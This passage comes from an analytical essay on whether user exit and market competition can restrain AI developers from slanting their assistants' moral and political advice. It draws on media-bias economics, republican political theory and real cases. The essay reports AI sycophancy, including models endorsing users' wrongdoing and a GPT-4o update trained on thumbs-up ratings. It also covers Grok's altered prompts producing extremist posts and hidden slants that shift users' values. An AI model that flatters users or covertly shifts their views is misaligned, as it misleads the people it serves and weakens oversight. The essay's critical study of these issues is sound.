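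0.6 × 0.95ᵗ

At the first review, the distance is 0.44 and the user stays. With full information, the user would have left on the first day, but the user has made no error at the review. By the second review, the distance has fallen to 0.32, and leaving looks even less attractive.

The outcome depends on when the user reviews the choice. After three months the user would find a distance of 0.51 and leave, but after four months the distance would be 0.49 and the user would stay. With reviews every six months, even drift of 3% a month would be just enough to keep this user. A user who started further away than about 0.68 would still leave at the first review. Exit therefore works against an assistant whose outlook is very different from the user's, but fails for users who start between 0.5 and about 0.68.

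Nobody has measured a monthly drift, and the effects of single conversations mostly fade, so the real figure could be close to zero. The illustration also assumes, generously, that users see the distance accurately. In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, readers rated articles that agreed with their own politics as less biased. If users judge assistants the same way, they will find a slant harder to notice as their own views move towards it.

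A written record of the user's earlier views would help. If the user had answered some moral questions before starting and compared the assistant's answers with those earlier answers at the review, the distance would still be 0.6. The record can't show whether the old view was better, since people also change their minds for good reasons, but it gives the user a standard that the assistant hasn't shaped.

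### Friends, critics and rival firms

Users can rely on others to notice influence they miss, as most people rely on others to test drugs and inspect restaurant kitchens. Friends may notice that a user has changed, and researchers, journalists and rival companies can study an assistant's answers in ways that a single user can't.

Researchers have a method that works well for detecting sudden changes. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) repeatedly ask a model the same open-ended questions before and after a change to its system prompt. They compare the average meaning of the two batches of answers, using the same kind of software that Jiang and colleagues used to compare rival models' wording. They then shuffle the answers between the batches many times to see how often chance would produce so large a difference. In tests with system prompts that made GPT-4o believe a political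 conspiracy theory but not mention it, the method detected all 62 changes, with one false alarm among 38 unchanged prompts. For Grok 4, it detected all 37 changes with no false alarms.

The method detects changes much better than users do, but it doesn't detect slant itself. It would miss an assistant that has had the same slant since its release, and it might flag a harmless revision. Someone still has to read the answers and decide whether the new ones are worse.

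Critics can get that judgement wrong, or at least disagree widely. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that the Washington Post tested popular assistants on controversial political questions in 2026 and found that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered both sides. The Post reported that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes a replication that got similar results with the Post's instructions. Without the 30-word limit on answers, the share fell to 62%. Removing all of the Post's instructions on style and length lowered it to 34%, and then removing questions with a fringe option, such as conquering territory for resources, lowered it to 15.8%.

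Even in the replication, AI models that scored GPT-5.5's answers for subtler preferences rated 72.6% of them as leaning at least somewhat left. A reader of the two reports could reasonably conclude either that ChatGPT is very biased or that it is only mildly biased. Short political questions may also miss values that appear in longer conversations. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through unfolding scenarios, such as a dispute over a union, and found that they expressed a wider range of values than when asked directly. The models also took firmer positions, though the scenarios pressed them to take a side.

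Rival firms have the strongest motive to expose a slant, but also a motive to exaggerate it. Their descriptions of their own products aren't reliable either. The social media company Gab says it built its assistant, Arya, on conservative principles. Yet in the Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Post's method may have inflated that figure, but conservatives who chose Arya for its conservative label still have reason to check what it tells them.

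### When everyone gets a different answer

Outside comparison works best when an assistant tells everyone much the same thing. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT accounts different opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, either through the assistant's memory or through written instructions. They then asked eight questions on other subjects, and the answers followed the politics that the opinions implied. Answers for the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and those for the Democratic persona mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often.

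The study was small and used GPT-4o, but it shows why an audit run from a new account may not reflect what a long-standing user sees. If Alice and her sister compare answers and find a difference, they can't tell whether it comes from the assistant's outlook or from what it remembers about each of them. A developer that wanted to hide a slant could restrict it to accounts with a long history, which auditors rarely have.

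Personalisation makes comparison harder, but still possible. Auditors can create accounts with different histories, as Karadal and Keküllüoğlu did, or ask volunteers to share real conversations. Alice can ask the same assistant her question with its memory turned off, and then ask a rival assistant. These checks take effort, and she will make them only if she already suspects something or checks habitually.

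### Whether a few attentive users can protect the rest

Attentive users may protect inattentive ones, because a developer might avoid slanting its answers if enough users would notice and leave. Users who can leave easily may protect those who can't in the same way.

How many users must leave to deter a slant depends on how much the slant is worth to the developer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer earns $5 a month from each user and that slanted answers would bring in another $0.50 for each user who stays. The slant stops being profitable once about 9% of users leave. In the e-book experiment, a larger share than that noticed the bias, even when the chatbot tried to hide it. But users who notice may not leave, and only about one in seven of the participants who had kept their book gave it up after learning the truth. If 22% of users notice the slant and only one in seven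 of those objects enough to leave, the developer loses about 3% of its users and the slant is still profitable.

Attentive users must also object to the same things other users would object to if they noticed them. If people notice a slant mainly when they disagree with it, the pressure will come from its opponents, and a slant that most attentive users liked would go unpunished. Attentive users must also receive the same answers as everyone else, because a developer could slant only the answers given to people who don't check them.

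### Education and company shape preferences too

A defender of competition can reply that parents, schools and friends shape everyone's values, yet a person raised as a Catholic can still judge Catholicism. If informed exit required values free of outside influence, no one could make an informed decision to leave anything.

Alice only needs some standard that didn't come from Ward, and she can have learned it from her parents, a novel or a rival assistant. People raised in a religion do leave it, often because of something they learned elsewhere. Other influences can therefore protect users, but they have to be fairly strong. Suppose that each month, friends and reading undo 5% of the drifting user's movement so far from the starting point. The distance at the six-month review is then 0.46 instead of 0.44, and the user still stays. These influences would have to be about four times as strong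 for the user to leave.

The comparison with education also gives little support to the claim that exit restrains developers. Children can't easily judge how schools have influenced them, and most can't leave, so societies don't rely on pupils leaving to stop schools from misusing their influence.

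## What departing users teach developers

If 1,000 people stop using Ward's assistant this month, Ward learns the number at once but has to guess why they left. Price, speed or a missing feature would be a sensible first guess. In a survey by Awan and colleagues, ChatGPT users rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important reasons for choosing it than better answers.

Even if Ward knew why users left, the assistant's values might not improve. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 left because they found the assistant too left-wing and 50 because they found it too right-wing. Moving its answers to the right would please people like the 60 but drive away more people like the 50. Ward could keep both groups by having the assistant agree with each user's opinions, but nobody would get better advice.

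Economists have studied a similar problem in the news business. Their models differ on whether competition reduces slant, mainly because they use different assumptions about what readers want and can check.

### Readers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assumed that people like news that confirms their beliefs. In their model, a newspaper learns a fact *d*, such as the change in unemployment, and reports *d* + *s*, where *s* is the slant. It can slant the report without lying, by leaving out inconvenient details. A reader who believes *b* gets this much satisfaction from the paper:

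*r* − *χs*² − *φ*(*d* + *s* − *b*)² − *P*

Here *r* is the basic value of reading the news, *P* is the price, *χ* is the reader's dislike of slant, and *φ* is their dislike of news that contradicts their beliefs.

If *φ* is zero, newspapers report the plain facts whether there is one of them or two, and competition only lowers the price. If *φ* is positive and all readers share the belief *b*, the most satisfying slant is:

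*s* = *φ*(*b* − *d*) / (*χ* + *φ*)

When *χ* and *φ* are equal, the report falls halfway between the fact and the belief. A second newspaper makes the news cheaper but no more accurate, because a paper that slanted less would lose readers to its rival.

When readers disagree, competition can increase slant. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the truth is 0, and *χ* and *φ* are again equal. A single newspaper that sells to everyone reports 0. Two rivals report −0.75 and 0.75, because each slants towards a point beyond its most extreme readers. They move apart because similar newspapers have to compete on price. But someone who reads both can recover the facts, since each paper prints what the other leaves out.

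Developers have less reason to move apart in this way, because most people use assistants for free or pay a flat subscription. But an assistant, unlike a newspaper, can slant its answers towards each user's beliefs. Each user then resembles the market in which all readers agree, where competition doesn't reduce slant. Comparing two assistants wouldn't help much, because both would lean towards what the user already thinks.

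Users exert this kind of pressure just by choosing the assistant they enjoy more, without having to notice a slant or know its direction. Informed exit is much harder because it requires both, so competition can reward developers whose assistants agree with users even when it can't punish them for unwelcome influence.

### Rivals who meet in the middle

The economist Harold Hotelling's 1929 model is often used to explain why rivals become alike. In its simplest version, two ice-cream sellers on a beach charge the same price, and everyone walks to the nearer one. Each seller gains customers by moving towards the other, so both end up in the middle.

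The result depends on the price being fixed. If the sellers also choose their prices, and the inconvenience of walking rises steeply with distance, they move apart to avoid a price war, as the newspapers do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. AI assistants have similar prices, so the fixed-price version fits them better. It could help explain why Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles on Swedish politics, though shared training data could also be the reason.

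Clustering near the middle would prevent extreme defaults, but users with views far from it would have no assistant close to their own outlook. The middle also depends on what existing users think, which may be wrong. A developer that personalises its answers doesn't have to choose one position, because it can adapt to each customer's outlook.

### Readers who want the truth

Slant can arise even if nobody enjoys it. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005, journal version 2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro assumed that readers want only accurate information but can't directly observe a source's quality. These readers therefore trust a source more when it says what they already thought likely.

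Suppose Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that her father's illness will progress slowly. Half of all assistants always predict such illnesses correctly, and the other half are right 80% of the time, but she doesn't know which kind of assistant she has. If her assistant honestly predicts slow progression, the chance that she has the better kind rises from 50% to 53%. If it predicts fast progression, the chance falls to 44%. A developer that wants her trust therefore has a reason to make its assistant predict slow progression too often, although this makes its advice less useful to her.

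Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this incentive weakens when the truth is likely to come out, because a false report then damages the source's reputation. Competition also weakens it, because a rival may expose the error. They point out that weather reports show little bias, and that local sports columnists don't excessively favour their own teams when predicting results. Television news before the 2000 American presidential election also treated Bush and Gore more equally in more competitive markets.

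This result depends on people discovering errors and on rivals having different owners. If one company owns every news outlet, the slant can stay the same however many outlets there are. Assistants that run on the same model may have a similar weakness.

Alice will eventually learn how fast her father's illness progresses, but not how much she owed him. Competition should therefore improve an assistant's factual accuracy more than its moral advice, except where that advice rests on facts someone can check.

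Research on newspapers suggests that customers can influence political slant more than owners do. The Economist's *A Biased Market* describes a study of American dailies in which readers' political views explained about a fifth of the measured slant, and ownership explained virtually none. This supports the idea that the market restrains owners, but the market does so by pulling newspapers towards what their readers already believe.

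### An experiment on flattery

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of its users too readily. The best evidence on whether users reward it comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than other people did. They also tested the models on Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community said yes. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

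In one of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received endorsement felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In messages that participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

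Yet people preferred the assistant that endorsed them. Across the experiments, they rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. They often described it as objective or fair. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism. Participants also only said they would return, and nobody tracked whether they did. The 13% is therefore a poor guide to how many customers a developer would lose by making its assistant more candid.

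It is also unclear why people trusted the agreeable assistant. They may have enjoyed its approval, as Mullainathan and Shleifer assume, or taken agreement as a sign of good judgement, as Gentzkow and Shapiro assume. If they wanted accuracy, seeing the results of bad advice should change their minds. But someone who loses a friend after refusing to apologise may never connect the loss with the assistant's advice.

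### The update that users liked

A developer that trains a model on its users' feedback can end up with one that flatters them, as OpenAI did in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had trained the model to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

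OpenAI first gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and released the update on 24 and 25 April. After two days of monitoring, it changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the harm. It began restoring the earlier version the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would test for sycophancy before launches and treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay a launch.

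The company withdrew the update after only a few days, so departures probably had little influence on the decision. Complaints and the staff's judgement seem to have mattered more, though fear of losing users later may have encouraged the company to act fast. The episode also fits Mullainathan and Shleifer's assumption that people like agreement but dislike blatant slant. Competition may discourage flattery that users find embarrassing but leave a milder kind that they mistake for good advice.

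### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that by 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back. Only paying users regained it, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025).

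*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Many users also resented losing the choice of model, and Lai argues that this helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about rights. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found that about 30% of roughly 57,400 classifiable posts concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI.

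People who protested GPT-4o's removal mainly objected to losing a companion, having their routine disrupted and not being consulted. Few seem to have objected to the model's influence on their values, and many wanted more time with it. That influence may have partly caused their attachment.

OpenAI (2026) says that user feedback also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained more personality, better support for creative work and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It then announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage understates the model's popularity among the subscribers who had access to it. If it referred to all 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, it would mean 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of the 50 million subscribers that OpenAI reported that month. Users protested again, and Fortune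 (2026) describes thousands of messages about GPT-4o arriving during a podcast with Altman, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

The case is good evidence that users can make a developer reverse a decision, but weaker evidence that the reversal improved the assistant's values, because GPT-4o was one of the models that endorsed users too readily in research by Cheng and colleagues. Warmth is different from flattery, though. In one of their experiments, a warmer style did not significantly change how much the advice affected people's judgements. OpenAI could therefore have given users the friendliness they missed without giving them a model that endorsed whatever they had done.

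Users may also have misjudged what they had lost. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested several generations of GPT models and concluded that something other than empathy had changed. A developer that takes the complaints literally might fix the wrong thing.

### QuitGPT

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's Claude models for the US military. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. Hours later, OpenAI reached an agreement to deploy its AI on classified military networks, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT.

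Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports Sensor Tower's estimates that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

Use of ChatGPT initially fell less than the uninstall figure suggests. Its number of daily American users fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but was only 2% below the previous week's level, so an ordinary weekend lull may explain much of the fall. Worldwide, ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude.

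The surge in uninstalls lasted for weeks. Huang reports that uninstalls peaked at about 200% above average in the week of 9 to 15 March, and that many who left appeared to move to Claude. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports year-over-year increases of 413% in March and 132% in April. Some of the increase reflects ChatGPT's growth, since more people had the app to remove. ChatGPT regained first place in the App Store, according to 9to5Mac.

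Claude kept its gains for longer. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that Claude's share of daily American chatbot app users rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%. But ChatGPT's share was already falling from the 69.1% that Nolan (2026) reports for January 2025 in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. It fell by about 2 percentage points a month in the year before the agreement, and by about 2.4 a month from January to April 2026. The boycott may have helped Claude more than it sped up ChatGPT's decline. Anthropic also released an import tool and extended memory to free users, which probably helped Claude too.

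People who joined the boycott objected to OpenAI's conduct, not to ChatGPT's influence on their own values. Altman later called the contract "opportunistic and sloppy", but cancelling it would not have changed ChatGPT's advice about marriage, taxes or ageing parents.

### Grok's altered instructions

The Grok case is the one most directly about influence over values. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. The company began publishing Grok's prompts and promised tighter review of changes and round-the-clock monitoring.

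In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the instruction, deleted posts and apologised. Users and journalists spotted both problems quickly because the answers were extreme and public. A subtler instruction that affected only private conversations could have lasted much longer.

It is hard to tell whether Grok lost many users because of these incidents. The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reports that Grok's share of monthly users was below 5% in May 2026, but a small share doesn't show that people left over its politics. xAI also launched Grok 4 in the same week as the July posts, so any change in use that month could have had more than one cause.

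xAI corrected the most embarrassing behaviour without making Grok politically similar to its rivals. In the Swedish study a year later, Grok still differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. A distinctive outlook may attract enough users to make up for those it repels, much as a partisan newspaper can do well without pleasing everyone.

### Discipline, flattery and brand image

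A defender of competition can point out that these companies responded quickly. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update and restored GPT-4o within days, and xAI changed Grok's instructions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Claude's rise after Anthropic refused the Pentagon as a sign that the company's mission and market success may go together more than critics had assumed.

Choosing a company by its conduct can be reasonable when users can't judge an assistant's influence directly. Anthropic risked its federal contracts by refusing, and a company that takes that risk may also be more careful about how its assistant treats people. But the link is indirect, because a company could sell either a flattering or an honest assistant whether or not it accepts military contracts. If users reward conduct that makes headlines, developers have more reason to improve that conduct than the answers nobody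 checks.

Ciriello argues in *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing* that leaving ChatGPT achieves little because its rivals have similar military ties. The US military reportedly used Claude in Venezuela and Iran, and Google and Microsoft have long supplied military and intelligence agencies. On this view, a boycott lets users feel that they have acted while the industry's power stays the same. The objection goes too far if it means that all the companies behaved alike, since Anthropic refused a demand and OpenAI made a deal. But Ciriello is right that there is a limit on exit, because users can't reward conduct that no available company offers.

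A more serious worry is that competition could make assistants worse. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* calls competition toxic when companies profit from practices that harm their users. Its main example is advertising based on tracking people. According to the UK's competition authority, publishers that give up tracking earn around 70% less from advertising, so even companies that would prefer to respect privacy have a strong reason to track people.

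Flattery could work in the same way. Suppose two developers have 100 users each, and either can take 10 users from the other by being the only one that flatters. If both flatter, each still has 100 users, but all 200 get worse advice, and neither developer can stop alone without losing 10 users. A monopolist would have no rival to take users from, so in this example competition makes the advice worse.

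Real developers can escape this trap if enough users want candour and can recognise it. Advertising may make escape harder, because it rewards developers for keeping people in conversation. OpenAI has begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT, and by May 2026 an average of 17% of the chatbot's daily users were seeing them, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by The Nation Thailand. Subscriptions reward developers for keeping customers, which may encourage them to think longer term, but people also keep paying for flattery they enjoy.

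The cases suggest that market pressure disciplines developers only in a limited way. Developers responded to problems that many people could see, such as a missing model, crude flattery or praise of Hitler. None of the cases involved many users noticing a gradual influence on their values, leaving because of it and getting the developer to remove it. The GPT-4o protests and the sycophancy experiments suggest that when users' preferences do affect an assistant's manner, they can push it towards seeking approval as easily as towards honesty.

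Developers learned much more from complaints than from departures. Cancellations may have made OpenAI take the GPT-4o protests seriously, but users' posts explained what they missed about the model. Developers could learn more by asking people why they are leaving, and by asking them months later whether they regret following any of the model's advice. The answers would help identify bad advice whose results users eventually see, but would miss any influence that users never noticed or had come to approve of.

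## Whether consumer choice can replace political accountability

Suppose the first five premises held in Ashby, the town with four assistants, so that users could notice a slant, switch assistants and push developers to do better. A referendum is coming, and one assistant still favours a yes vote because most of its users like it that way. Residents who use another assistant, or none, can't change this by switching, and under the sixth premise they are not owed any other way to change it.

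### Customers and citizens

Customers and citizens can both put pressure on powerful people, but in different ways.

| | Customers who can leave | Citizens who can vote and contest decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | People who use or pay for the assistant | All citizens, whether or not they use it |
| How much each counts | Roughly in proportion to the revenue they bring | Equally, at least in the vote |
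| What they can decide | Which of the available assistants to use | Which rules all developers must follow, and who makes those rules |
| What happens to the minority | It can keep a different assistant | It must obey the rules until it can change them |

Suppose Ward, the developer that favours professional care, has 900 free users who each bring in $1 a month from advertising, and 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. The subscribers are a tenth of its users but provide 69% of its revenue. If a change to the assistant's answers would drive away 200 free users but keep 15 subscribers who would otherwise leave, Ward would lose $200 a month in advertising and keep $300 in subscriptions. The change is profitable even though it drives away more than thirteen users for every one it keeps. People who don't use the assistant have no effect on this calculation.

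Real democracies also give some people more influence than others, for example through donations and lobbying. People generally regard this as a fault, but few object when a shop pays more attention to its best customers.

Markets serve minorities better than majority votes do in one respect. If a tenth of Ashby's people want an assistant with a particular religious outlook, they can have one as long as somebody finds it worth supplying. A majority vote on how assistants should talk about religion might take it away. Consumer choice therefore works well for questions that each person can settle separately, but less well when one person's choice affects others.

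Customers also lack most of the powers that make up political accountability. Alice can ask Ward why its assistant favours professional care, but Ward doesn't have to answer. She can stop using the assistant, but she can't overrule Ward's decision for anyone else or remove the people who made it.

### The case for exit

The strongest philosophical defence of exit comes from republicanism, a tradition in political thought unrelated to the American party. Republicans define freedom as the absence of domination. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, to dominate someone is to be able to interfere in some of their choices at will and with impunity. Modern republicans mostly want to prevent this through forms of voice, such as elections, courts and protest. In *Exit Left* (2017), the political theorist Robert Taylor argues that they have neglected exit.

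Taylor starts from Pettit's example of a person who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard, with instructions to return it only at a day's notice. A friend who refuses to hand it over at once isn't dominating the owner, because the friend is following the owner's instructions. Taylor then imagines a market in which many people offer to keep keys on different terms. The owner could choose the terms they wanted and drop a bad key-keeper without much explanation. The threat of leaving would also make key-keepers take complaints seriously, so exit can both replace voice and strengthen it.

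Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, argues that competitive markets protect people from arbitrary power much as the rule of law does. In a perfectly competitive market, a seller that charges more than the market price loses its customers, so it can't exploit them with impunity, and no individual sets the price.

This argument is harder to apply to values. Perfect competition removes sellers' power over prices partly because they all sell the same thing, but the competition argument requires assistants to differ so that users have a real choice, and those differences leave each developer with some power. If only one assistant in Ashby reasons from a tradition that Alice trusts, its developer can make some changes she dislikes before she leaves. Taylor recognises a similar effect among hospitals, which have more power over nurses' wages when they differ in location or safety record.

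Taylor doesn't think all discretion is domination. A diner who orders the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant lets the chef decide what to serve. This is harmless if the diner expects to benefit, can eat elsewhere next time, and gets a meal within limits both sides understand, which rule out a burrito. Alice might similarly choose Ward's assistant because she wants frank advice rather than a neutral list of options. But while a diner recognises a burrito immediately, Alice can hold Ward to the limits only if she can tell when its advice goes beyond them.

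Taylor also doesn't expect markets to provide this protection on their own. Leaving must be legal and affordable, and it must hurt whoever abuses their power. Governments may have to break up cartels, inform people about their alternatives and give them money to move. In the earlier article, Taylor adds that democratic institutions should approve and supervise competitive markets. Taylor's argument supports using exit to check developers, but not the claim that exit makes political accountability unnecessary, because citizens must still have the power to create and correct the market.

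A simpler libertarian view is that users' consent is enough to justify a developer's influence. Anderson (2015), in *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, quotes a classic statement of the consent argument by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who claimed that a firm has no more authority over its workers than a customer has over a grocer, since either side can only end the relationship or sue. If that is true of a boss who gives orders all day, it should be even truer of an AI assistant whose advice people can ignore. On this view, users who keep using the assistant have accepted its influence, and nobody else has a right to object.

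### The case against relying on exit

Anderson replies that, by this reasoning, Mussolini was not a dictator, because Italians could emigrate. The possibility of emigration may give rulers a reason to restrain themselves, but they keep their authority. Anderson calls most American workplaces private governments. Managers give orders and punish disobedience, and workers have little say in how managers do this. Workers can quit, but they can't remove the boss, and quitting often hurts them more than it hurts the firm.

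Anderson also compares the workplace with coverture, the old common-law rule that gave a husband control of his wife's property, wages and movements. Even if couples had been free to divorce at will and negotiate different terms, women would still have had good reason to object to coverture as the standard marriage contract, because most would have had to bargain from subjection. Anderson concludes that people's agreement to one of the options they are offered doesn't justify the range of options.

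An assistant's developer has much less power over users than an employer has over workers. Ward doesn't give Alice orders or punish her for ignoring its advice, so she is more like a grocer's customer than an employee. But Anderson's point about the range of options still applies. If all four of Ashby's developers can change their assistants' hidden instructions without notice, Alice can switch developers but can't get better terms. Those terms depend partly on laws about contracts, liability and disclosure, so political decisions have already shaped the market she chooses from.

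Pettit argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that people can lack freedom even under a ruler who treats them well. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax that American colonists hated, but asserted a right to make whatever laws it liked for them. The colonists resented this because any relief depended on Parliament's goodwill. A virtuous ruler would not solve the problem, since even virtuous people can become corrupt or have lapses. By the same reasoning, Ward might give balanced advice today and still have a troubling power to slant it next week.

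Pettit counts misrepresenting a person's options by deception or manipulation as interference. A developer that could secretly mislead its users might therefore dominate them, even though its assistant gives no orders. Open persuasion would not count as interference in the same way.

Pettit also considers whether staying in a state amounts to consent if people are free to leave, and cites Taylor's work on the similar argument about jobs. Pettit accepts that the idea might work in principle but thinks it can't work in practice, because states control their borders and nobody can live outside all of them. Free movement also would not help people if every state dominated its members. Pettit wants citizens to share equally in controlling the state. They would have equal access to influence over it and would impose limits on it that everyone willing to live with others as equals could accept.

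A defender of exit can answer that most of these objections apply better to states than to assistants. Alice can change assistants far more easily than she can emigrate, and she can live without one. If users notice slants and leave because of them, Ward can't mislead them with impunity. This is a good reply for adults who choose their own assistants, as long as the earlier premises hold.

### When the most demanding users leave first

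Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's best-known example is a state school that starts to decline. The parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people most likely to fight for improvement. The pressure their departure puts on the school to improve may not make up for the loss of their complaints. The families who remain are often those who can't afford to leave.

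Something similar could happen with assistants. Suppose 50 of Ward's 1,000 users regularly complain about its moral advice, and 30 of them move to its rival, Hearth. If every user brings in the same revenue, Ward loses only 3% of its income but 60% of its regular critics. The remaining 970 users get the same advice, and fewer people object to it.

Hirschman also recognised that a credible threat to leave makes people's complaints more effective. Taylor combines the two effects. When leaving first becomes possible, the most vulnerable people may be worse off, because only their better-placed allies can go. If leaving keeps getting easier, the vulnerable can also leave or threaten to, and they may end up safer than when nobody could. Taylor therefore wants to make exit easier for them, for example by letting school funding follow each pupil, with more for poor families. Rich parents can always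 move to another district, so keeping everyone together isn't a realistic alternative.

As evidence, Taylor cites a 2013 Stanford study in which poor pupils at charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, made more progress than similar pupils at ordinary state schools. This suggests that leaving can benefit the pupils who leave, but it doesn't show what happened to those who stayed, who were Hirschman's concern.

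Developers probably respond to departures more than the state schools in Hirschman's example did, because they lose revenue when paying users leave. They have less reason to worry about losing free users, who may cost more to serve than they bring in. Vulnerable users can also stay for reasons other than money. A poor parent may know that a school is bad but be unable to afford another, whereas a lonely person who confides in a flattering assistant may not realise that anything is wrong. Making it cheaper to switch would help the parent more than the lonely person.

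### People whom exit can't protect

Some people use an assistant that their employer or school chose, so they can't simply leave it. Taylor proposes giving workers more power to change jobs, which should make employers treat them better in general. But few people would give up a salary and colleagues because they disliked an assistant's outlook. Children can't leave without an adult's help, so they depend on parents and school authorities to notice a problem and act.

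Others are affected by the assistant but never use it. Alice's father may not have a computer, yet Ward's advice to her could help decide whether he spends his last years at home. If Alice is satisfied with the advice, Ward has a satisfied customer even if her father objects. He can argue with her, but he can't cancel a subscription in protest because he isn't a customer.

The referendum in Ashby affects even more people this way. Suppose that without the slanted assistant, 4,960 people would vote yes and 5,040 would vote no. The slant moves 100 votes from no to yes, so yes wins by 5,060 to 4,940. The 7,500 people who use the other three assistants are also bound by the result.

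Assistants could also change a culture that everyone shares. If most people in Ashby came to see family care as old-fashioned, employers might stop giving leave to carers. A resident who had always ignored the assistants would then find it harder to look after a parent.

Individual choices can produce a result that everybody dislikes. Suppose each of Ashby's 10,000 residents gains 5 units of convenience from using an assistant, but each user's changed attitudes make every other resident 0.001 units worse off. If everyone uses it, each person gains 5 units and loses about 10. Nobody can avoid that loss by leaving, because a person who stops using the assistant gives up the 5 units and is still affected by everyone else's use. Baker compared this problem to pollution. The numbers are invented, and the cultural effect could just as easily be good.

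The best libertarian reply is that nobody has a right to control other people's opinions. Novels, sermons and conversations also change votes and customs, and people in a free society can't veto the books their neighbours read. If a father could veto every source that influenced his daughter, she would have no freedom of thought.

This reply is persuasive against a veto over what assistants tell people, but less so against accountability of every kind. Many separate authors and priests influence a town, and people can usually see who is speaking. A developer, by contrast, can give slightly slanted answers to a quarter of the voters at once, in conversations that the other residents never see. Non-users' claim is strongest when influence is concentrated, hidden and aimed at a decision that binds everyone. Even then, they may be entitled only to know about the influence and to help make general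 rules about it, not to choose the answers.

### When governments control the answers

Giving the public more power over assistants could lead to a worse concentration of influence than the one it was meant to prevent. Taylor warns that regulating relationships directly requires giving officials wide discretion, which they or the interest groups around them may abuse. A government that controls assistants' answers can reach every developer's users, while a developer that slants its answers reaches only its own. Peter recalls that after the printing press spread in the sixteenth century, political authorities decided who could run a press. In England, licensing led to a near-monopoly by a London guild that lasted almost two centuries.

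China has the clearest modern example. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their services from producing content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. Before launch, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, and their providers must register their algorithms with the authorities. Under a technical standard, a provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The assistant must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5% of the questions on a list it should answer.

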